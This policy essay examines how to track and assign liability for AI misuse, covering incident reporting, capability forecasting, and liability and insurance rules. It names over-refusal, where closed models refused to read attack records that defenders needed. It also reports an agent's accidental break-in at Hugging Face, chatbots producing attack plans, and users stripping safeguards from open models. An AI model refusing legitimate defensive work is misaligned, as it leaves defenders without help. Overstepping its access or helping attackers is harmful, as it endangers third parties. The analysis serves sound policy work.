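Developers can watch how customers use their closed models, but not what people do with downloaded ones. Pilot tests by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no safeguards left on open models that users had altered to remove refusals. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper 2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face in November 2025 that people had deliberately trained to lack safeguards. It also notes that people who make child sexual abuse images favor open models because the models can run offline.

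The AI laws therefore work best if dangerous capabilities stay scarce, because most serious misuse then has to pass through a few companies' servers. If those capabilities spread, the companies may truthfully report no incidents while serious misuse happens elsewhere.

Some of the best evidence on misuse already comes from outside developers' incident reports. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said the group began using AI years ago. According to Juelich, it now uses AI in combat and daily operations. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked.

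### A reporting system for both futures

A system that survives the spread of dangerous capabilities has to collect reports from people who see the preparation or the damage.

| Who reports | What they can see | If capabilities stay scarce | If they spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Suspicious accounts, and what their own models do | Most serious misuse | A shrinking share of it |
| Companies and network defenders | Break-ins and attempts | Few AI-assisted attacks | Many more |
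| Hospitals and public health laboratories | Unusual illnesses and poisonings | Rare but vital cases | The same, perhaps more often |
| Sellers of DNA, chemicals and equipment | Suspicious orders and thefts | Attempts by trained people | Attempts by amateurs too |

Most of these channels already exist in some form. Doctors must report diseases such as anthrax, and the new American DNA policy requires approved suppliers to report flagged orders. European law gives companies that sell chemicals used in homemade explosives 24 hours to report a suspicious purchase. A government can widen these duties without setting up an AI regulator, and they are useful even against attackers who don't use AI.

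**Reporting should not depend on proof that AI was involved.** Hugging Face, with its own AI experts, could not tell which model had attacked it, so a county hospital can't be expected to. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from public information, explains that attribution is hard because investigators usually connect an attack to people through their relationships, messages and motives, and an AI agent has none of these in the usual sense. The company that developed the agent may provide an early lead. The study covers AI that acts on its own, but attribution is also hard when a criminal uses an agent. A reporting form can ask victims whether they suspect AI was involved and why.

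A single office should then compare reports from victims with reports from developers. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but didn't know its source, while OpenAI had the source. An office with both could have matched them without waiting for a public disclosure. It could also ask closed developers to search their logs for the activity a victim recorded. A developer that finds a match can close the account. If none does, the attacker may have used a private copy. A rising share of unmatched attacks would suggest that the capability had spread, and officials could use it as a trigger to move money from access controls to hardening.

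Such an office needs enough staff to answer quickly. PHP's security team handled about seven wrong, duplicate or unreproducible reports for each confirmed flaw. In October 2026, after a wave of serious software flaws, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cited a report that cyber responders were strained. Lambert, who generally favors open models, took this as a sign that the system was working. That may be true, but a strained office can't process thousands of extra reports and send useful warnings the same day. Automatic sorting would help, as it did at Hugging Face, if the office has a model that doesn't refuse to read attack data.

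### Forecasting capabilities

Forecasts can give defenders more time. In the formula used earlier, exposure is H − L − D, with H counted from the day a capability first appears in a closed model. If a forecast lets defenders start F months before that day, exposure falls to H − L − D − F. For example, if defenders need 12 months of work, the lag is six months and there is no deliberate delay, a forecast four months ahead cuts exposure from six months to two. Forecasting doesn't slow honest users, and it helps even if every developer publishes its weights.

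A forecast can be wrong by months about how long officials have to prepare. Suppose they worry about models that can finish 40-hour hacking tasks, and the best models can manage ten hours, which is two doublings away. Officials would have had 16 months at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, but only a little over nine at the faster rate it estimated three months later. If the next model then jumped ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did, they might have had almost no time. It is safer to use an early forecast to start work that would be useful even if the forecast is wrong, and to save burdensome restrictions for when tests confirm the ability.

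Developers are the first to know what their unreleased models can do. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries could give early warning of an incident like July's, but they aren't meant to predict what criminals could do with a comparable model.

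*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes an imaginary company that plans to publish a powerful model's weights. Its scientists disagree about whether the safeguards will hold, and its executives tend to think national security risks are overblown. If the executives report only their own conclusion, officials never hear about the disagreement. A rule requiring companies to send test results and any written dissent to government scientists before release would let officials judge for themselves. This matters most for open-weight models, because reporting a problem after the weights are published cannot undo their release.

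Laboratory tests are also a limited guide to what models do elsewhere. *Signals in the Noise* points to CRUX, a project involving Princeton and AISI, which asked an AI agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Such tasks show whether an agent can deal with real companies and their procedures, which a test with one right answer can't measure.

### Signs of a first major attack

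On October 15, 2026, Casper, Juelich and colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask which decisions led to it. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur, and two hypothetical scenarios.

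Casper told Pazzanese that a major event would mean more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is close to the threshold in California's law. He was fairly confident that the harm would probably come through biology, chemistry or hacking, which developers and government testers already watch. He was also fairly confident that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

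If Casper is right, some useful signs appear before any attack. Officials can track whether universal jailbreaks of the leading closed models are getting easier to find and how long companies take to fix them. They can also test each strong open-weight release and its most popular modified versions for dangerous biological and chemical abilities. A sharp rise in suspicious DNA orders from people with no laboratory would be a more direct sign.

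Predictions about a first event can be tested only once, after the damage is done. Even then, investigators have to find out which model the attackers used. If the attackers ran a downloaded model on a laptop and then destroyed the laptop, nobody may ever know. Requiring hosting companies to keep records for a limited time would help when attackers rent a model, but those records would also contain sensitive information about many honest users.

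*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research group CSIS, predicts instead that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary," with extremists using it opportunistically as it becomes part of ordinary software, especially for propaganda and recruitment. Juelich's interviews fit this pattern better than that of a single dramatic attack. Both predictions could come true. But if most of the harm follows the pattern CSIS predicts, reporting under a law that covers only events with more than 50 victims could show nothing for years while many smaller attacks became a little deadlier. Governments need a low threshold for collecting reports, even if they keep a high one for emergencies.

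### Paperwork, leaks and false comfort

Reporting paperwork costs AI developers little in total, since few companies train models above the legal thresholds, but it costs other organizations more. CISA estimated that its rule would cost industry about $1.4 billion and government about $1.2 billion over 11 years. The industry cost averages about $400 a year for each covered organization, though most of it would fall on those that suffer an attack.

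A bigger danger is that a company facing overlapping reporting deadlines will spend the first day of an attack filling in forms. SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, and New York will be able to do the same, according to Davis Polk. A shared form, with a brief first report and fuller updates later, would solve most of the problem.

Details in a report can also help attackers. When the identification numbers of two PHP flaws leaked two days early, the maintainers had to rush out the fixes. A database of unfixed weaknesses would be even more useful to attackers. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any. California limits access to its most sensitive reports, those about internal use of models, to staff who need them.

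Secrecy also has a drawback, as Toner complained in July: defenders can't learn from a report they never see. Agencies can disclose incidents in stages. Affected companies need the technical details immediately, other defenders need them once a fix is ready, and the public needs to know quickly that something happened and who was responsible. Hugging Face published useful lessons the same week it detected the intrusion, without waiting for a complete account.

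The drawback officials are most likely to overlook is that a year without incident reports is less reassuring when attackers use private copies of a model. Suppose there are three serious attempts at misuse in a year. If a reporting system has an 80% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches none is under 1%. If most attackers use private copies and the chance of catching each attempt falls to 10%, the chance of catching none is 73%. An official who began the year thinking that three attempts were as likely as none should, after a year without reports, put the chance of three attempts below 1% under the first system and at about 42% under the second. An official who doesn't know which system is in place can't draw either conclusion.

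In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for a related mistake, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They recommend that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophe scenarios, including unprecedented ones, and estimate the likelihood and damage of each, which guards against treating a lack of past incidents as proof of safety.

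Governments can also measure how much their reporting systems miss. They can send test orders to DNA suppliers, stage break-ins at utilities that have agreed to take part, and plant suspicious accounts at AI companies, then count how many reports reach the right office and how long each takes. If only two of 20 staged incidents produce a report, a year with few reports is weak evidence that few real incidents occurred.

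## Liability and insurance

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can change what a company does before any harm occurs. A developer that expects to pay for attacks made with its model has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them, and it knows the model better than any regulator. Officials therefore don't need to know which safeguards work best. Incident reports can support liability by serving as evidence in lawsuits.

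The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### Three rules for deciding who pays

Under **negligence**, a company pays for harm it caused by taking less care than a reasonable company would have. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by the chance that it would have prevented that harm.

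Under **strict liability**, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Under **product liability**, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product. The victim has to show a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, but often doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

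If a criminal gets past a model's safeguards with a trick that no careful developer would have foreseen, the developer pays nothing under a negligence rule, and the victims bear the loss. The developer pays under strict liability. The result under product liability depends on whether the court considers the model defective.

### Why a firm that can't pay takes too little care

Suppose a strictly liable developer can choose among three levels of safeguards, and a successful attack using its model would cause $10 billion of harm. The figures are invented.

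| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of an attack | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus expected damages, firm with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $300 million | $30 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $110 million | $20 million |
| Strong | $50 million | 0.2% | $70 million | $52 million |

A firm that could pay the full $10 billion in damages would choose the strong safeguards, which are also best for society. A firm with $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected damages are a tenth of the expected harm. It therefore chooses the basic safeguards, which make an attack five times as likely as it would be with the strong ones.

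The strong safeguards cost $40 million more than the basic ones and cut the chance of an attack by 0.8 percentage points, so they are worth buying only for a firm with more than $5 billion to lose. A firm with less than $500 million to lose wouldn't buy even the basic ones. Under a negligence rule, if courts treat the strong safeguards as reasonable care, a firm that adopts them owes nothing after an attack, and the $5 billion threshold falls slightly, to $4 billion.

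Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the damages it owes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a study of AI legal advice, applies this idea to start-ups and cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that firms disregard any liability beyond their assets.

People harmed by an AI product may be able to collect little if its developer goes bankrupt, as may happen with Character.AI, which runs chatbot companions. A court let a product liability claim over a minor's suicide go ahead, ruling that the app could be a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. In October 2026 the company announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company said in a December announcement that the winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million. Anyone with an unpaid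 claim has to share what is left with the other creditors.

### Who can pay when someone misuses a model

Suppose a criminal uses a modified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients are injured. The patients could try to sue six parties.

| Party | Why a court might make it pay | If capabilities stay scarce | If they spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak safeguards, or publishing a dangerous model | One of a few known, mostly wealthy firms | May be abroad, and nobody may know which model it was |
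| Host that ran the model | Ignoring obvious abuse | Often the developer itself | Known only if the attacker rented the model |
| Person who modified it | Removing the safeguards | Rare, because the weights are private | Often anonymous, with little money |
| Deployer (a business that used the model in its own product) | Giving the model too much access or too little supervision | Known, and often able to pay | The same, but the attacker may not need one |
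| Attacker | Committing the crime | Easier to trace through accounts | Harder to trace, and seldom able to pay |
| Owner of the insecure system | Leaving known flaws unfixed | Known | Known |

The attacker deserves most of the blame but is the least useful party to hold liable. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people through a known flaw that the credit agency Equifax had not fixed. American prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military, who have not stood trial, but Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million.

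Courts have been reluctant to hold suppliers liable for other people's crimes. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the ammonium nitrate that they said the bombers had used. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, reasoning that the bombers' crime broke the legal link between the sale and the deaths. An AI developer could make the same argument. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse of AI.

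The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, has drafted two model state bills on AI liability. One makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and voids contracts that shift the cost onto others. The other treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone has "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the model. It also lets courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, so a victim could collect full damages from any of them able to pay.

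The word "unforeseeably" matters for open-weight models. People have already removed the refusals from thousands of them, so a developer could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable and would probably remain liable for what the modified copy did.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved one day earlier. The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

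Several of its rules suit hacking cases well. A manufacturer owes no less when a criminal also contributed to the harm. It is liable if the harm came from a missing safety update that it could have supplied. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

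Other rules narrow the directive's coverage. Only individuals can claim, so an injured patient could recover money but the hospital could not. The directive covers destroyed or corrupted personal data but doesn't list stolen data, though European privacy law may help there. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available, which might protect a developer from liability for a new kind of jailbreak. The preamble also states that information is not a product, according to the legal site Lexaris, so a developer might argue that the directive doesn't cover instructions for growing a pathogen.

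The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research is probably exempt, but a company that builds the same model into a paid service is liable for the whole service. Companies such as Moonshot, which give away weights but sell access to the same models, are a harder case. Supplying software for free still counts as commercial if it is part of a business, and so can supplying it in exchange for personal data, according to a chart from the privacy association IAPP (2024). Judges will have to decide whether giving away a model to win customers also counts.

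**American lawsuits.** Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The suits mainly concern harm to the chatbot's users, so even a victory for the states would not settle who pays when a user attacks a stranger.

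The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and an AI agent acting on its own may have none. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and nobody would be liable. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm of Georgetown University is more optimistic about ordinary civil law, which judges have adapted to new technology for centuries, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

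| Proposal | Who would pay | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and deployers who alter or misuse a system | Defective design, failure to warn and similar faults |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (2026) | Developers and users of agents | Failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, or deploying an agent recklessly |
| CLAIM Act draft (2026) | Developers | Harm from their agents, even if the developer took reasonable care |
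| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Developers | Their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The Hawley–Murphy bill includes criminal as well as civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

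Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It would add civil penalties and let states set stricter rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The liability clause, which Transformer reported in December, would fit OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim, the developer and the model were all eventually known. It fits deliberate misuse less well, because a criminal who tells a model to attack a hospital intends the harm. The Hawley–Murphy bill comes closer to covering such misuse, since a developer's liability would depend on the hacking skills it left available to users.

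### What insurance adds

Insurance can correct the problem in the numerical example. Suppose the law required the firm with $1 billion to insure against the full $10 billion loss, and the insurer set the premium equal to the expected harm. The premium would be $300 million with no safeguards, $100 million with basic ones and $20 million with strong ones. With the cost of the safeguards added, the firm would pay $300 million, $110 million or $70 million in total, so it would choose the strong ones.

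Insurance encourages safeguards only if the insurer can judge them. If it charged every developer $100 million whatever their safeguards, the cheapest choice would be to have none. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the tools insurers use against it, including deductibles, inspections, premiums based on individual risk, and refusing to cover careless clients. Insurers have sometimes made an industry safer this way, but they have also sometimes underpriced the danger to compete for customers.

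Trout expects the largest benefit where accidents hurt people who aren't customers, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. He recommends that governments require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. Under his proposal, a developer could not use an insurer it owned alone, because that would amount to insuring itself. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

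Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI liability. Since January 2026, standard forms have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy the missing cover separately.

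Some insurance against AI risks is already on sale. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies and exclusions. Munich Re concentrates on models whose performance declines, Armilla on false answers and wider AI liability, and Coalition on deepfakes. The comparison relies on what insurers advertise, so an actual claim could turn out differently.

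Leung and colleagues consider it a new problem for insurers that many policyholders depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, and a reserve of $30 million will almost always be enough. If all the clients use one model and a single flaw in it causes the losses, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims. The average loss is still $10 million, but the insurer needs a reserve of $1 billion to cover the worst case. The problem is greatest if capabilities stay with a few suppliers, which is also when developers are easiest to sue.

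The value of insurance for potential victims depends much less on whether dangerous capabilities spread. A hospital's cyber policy can pay out even if no one identifies the AI model the attacker used, and the insurer can require tested backups and quick security fixes. Broad AI exclusions threaten this protection, because an insurer might refuse to pay for an ordinary break-in on the grounds that the criminals probably used AI, and the hospital could not prove otherwise. Insurance regulators could limit such exclusions to the policyholder's own use of AI.

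### Liability in each future

If dangerous capabilities stay scarce, liability for large developers works roughly as in the first table. A criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards has few alternatives, so the strong safeguards prevent $80 million a year of expected harm for an extra $40 million.

Suppose the capability spreads, and nine out of ten of the criminals stopped by the strong safeguards succeed with an open model instead. The safeguards then prevent only $8 million of harm. But a wealthy developer that pays for every attack made with its own model still saves $80 million in damages by spending $40 million on safeguards. It will keep buying them, and refusing more honest requests, for little public benefit. Nobody can collect from the people running anonymous copies, so liability gives them no reason to change.

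Legislators can reduce this overshoot by making a developer pay only when its model helped the attacker do materially more than freely available tools would have allowed. Anthropic proposed a similar test for rating jailbreaks. Under this rule, liability for routine hacking would shrink automatically as open models improve, but would remain high for capabilities that nobody has yet released. It would also fall heavily on the first company to release such a capability, whose caution makes the most difference. Courts would need reliable tests of what other models could do on the date of the attack.

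**Liability for poor security holds up better.** Equifax would have owed the same for its data breach if its attackers had used AI. A software maker that stops issuing updates, or a utility that ignores a fix for a year, is easy to identify whether or not dangerous capabilities spread. But courts could punish organizations that can't afford to do better, and a small clinic facing ruin may close instead of hiring security staff. Liability therefore suits software makers and large operators best, while small clinics need help installing fixes.

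**Liability for selling dangerous materials without checks also holds up.** A company that sells synthetic DNA without screening can be sued whether its customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. The Oklahoma City ruling is the obstacle to these suits. A law requiring every supplier to screen would give victims a clear duty to cite, and legislators could state that a customer's crime doesn't excuse a supplier that broke the law. The cost to honest sellers would be small, because proper screening would give them a defense.

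### Objections and replies

**Fear of lawsuits can discourage research.** A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use, so it may choose not to test. Universities and volunteers may stop publishing. A developer is also more likely to be sued for helping an attacker than for refusing to help a defender, so liability pushes it toward refusing both. Even without a lawsuit, closed models refused to read the records of the attack on Hugging Face when the company needed help.

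Narrow rules address part of the objection. The EU exempts non-commercial open-source software, and the strict liability bill from the Future of Life Institute covers only frontier developers and catastrophic harm. Europe's presumption against companies that withhold evidence also makes it riskier to hide a test. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, goes further and would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in return for transparency about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). This would encourage disclosure but weaken the incentive to be careful. The Manhattan Institute's proposed safe harbor for companies that publish open models would offer relief from antitrust law, but not from damages for misuse.

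**Victims often can't prove which model caused the harm.** *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that a model's behavior depends on both its developer and its user, and that there are few precedents for dividing the blame. Incident reports and hosting records can supply evidence, but the European presumptions help only victims who already know whose product to blame. In 1980 California's highest court faced a similar problem when women harmed by a drug could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. It let them collect from the makers according to market share. Those pills were practically identical, whereas AI models differ widely in their safeguards, so the same rule would make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones' products.

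In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball questions whether lawsuits should govern frontier model development at all, particularly when a customer's misuse causes the harm. His objection is strongest for general abilities such as programming, where a developer can't separate good uses from bad ones. It is weaker for help with pathogens, which a developer can restrict without losing many customers.

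**The worst damages are too large for anyone to pay or insure.** In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed a partial answer, which is for courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. If a type of safeguard failure is 1,000 times as likely to cause a $10 million incident as a $1 trillion one, adding $1 billion to the award in each small case would make the developer's expected payments reflect the larger danger. But a judge would have to estimate that ratio, and nobody has good data on it.

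Nuclear power is another model. Since 1957 American law has combined private insurance for reactor operators with a limit on their total liability. Operators now carry $500 million of cover per site and would share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool among AI developers could pay for a severe cyberattack if capabilities stayed with a few firms, but it could not cover a pandemic as costly as Covid, which Cutler and Summers estimate cost the United States about a thousand times the nuclear limit.
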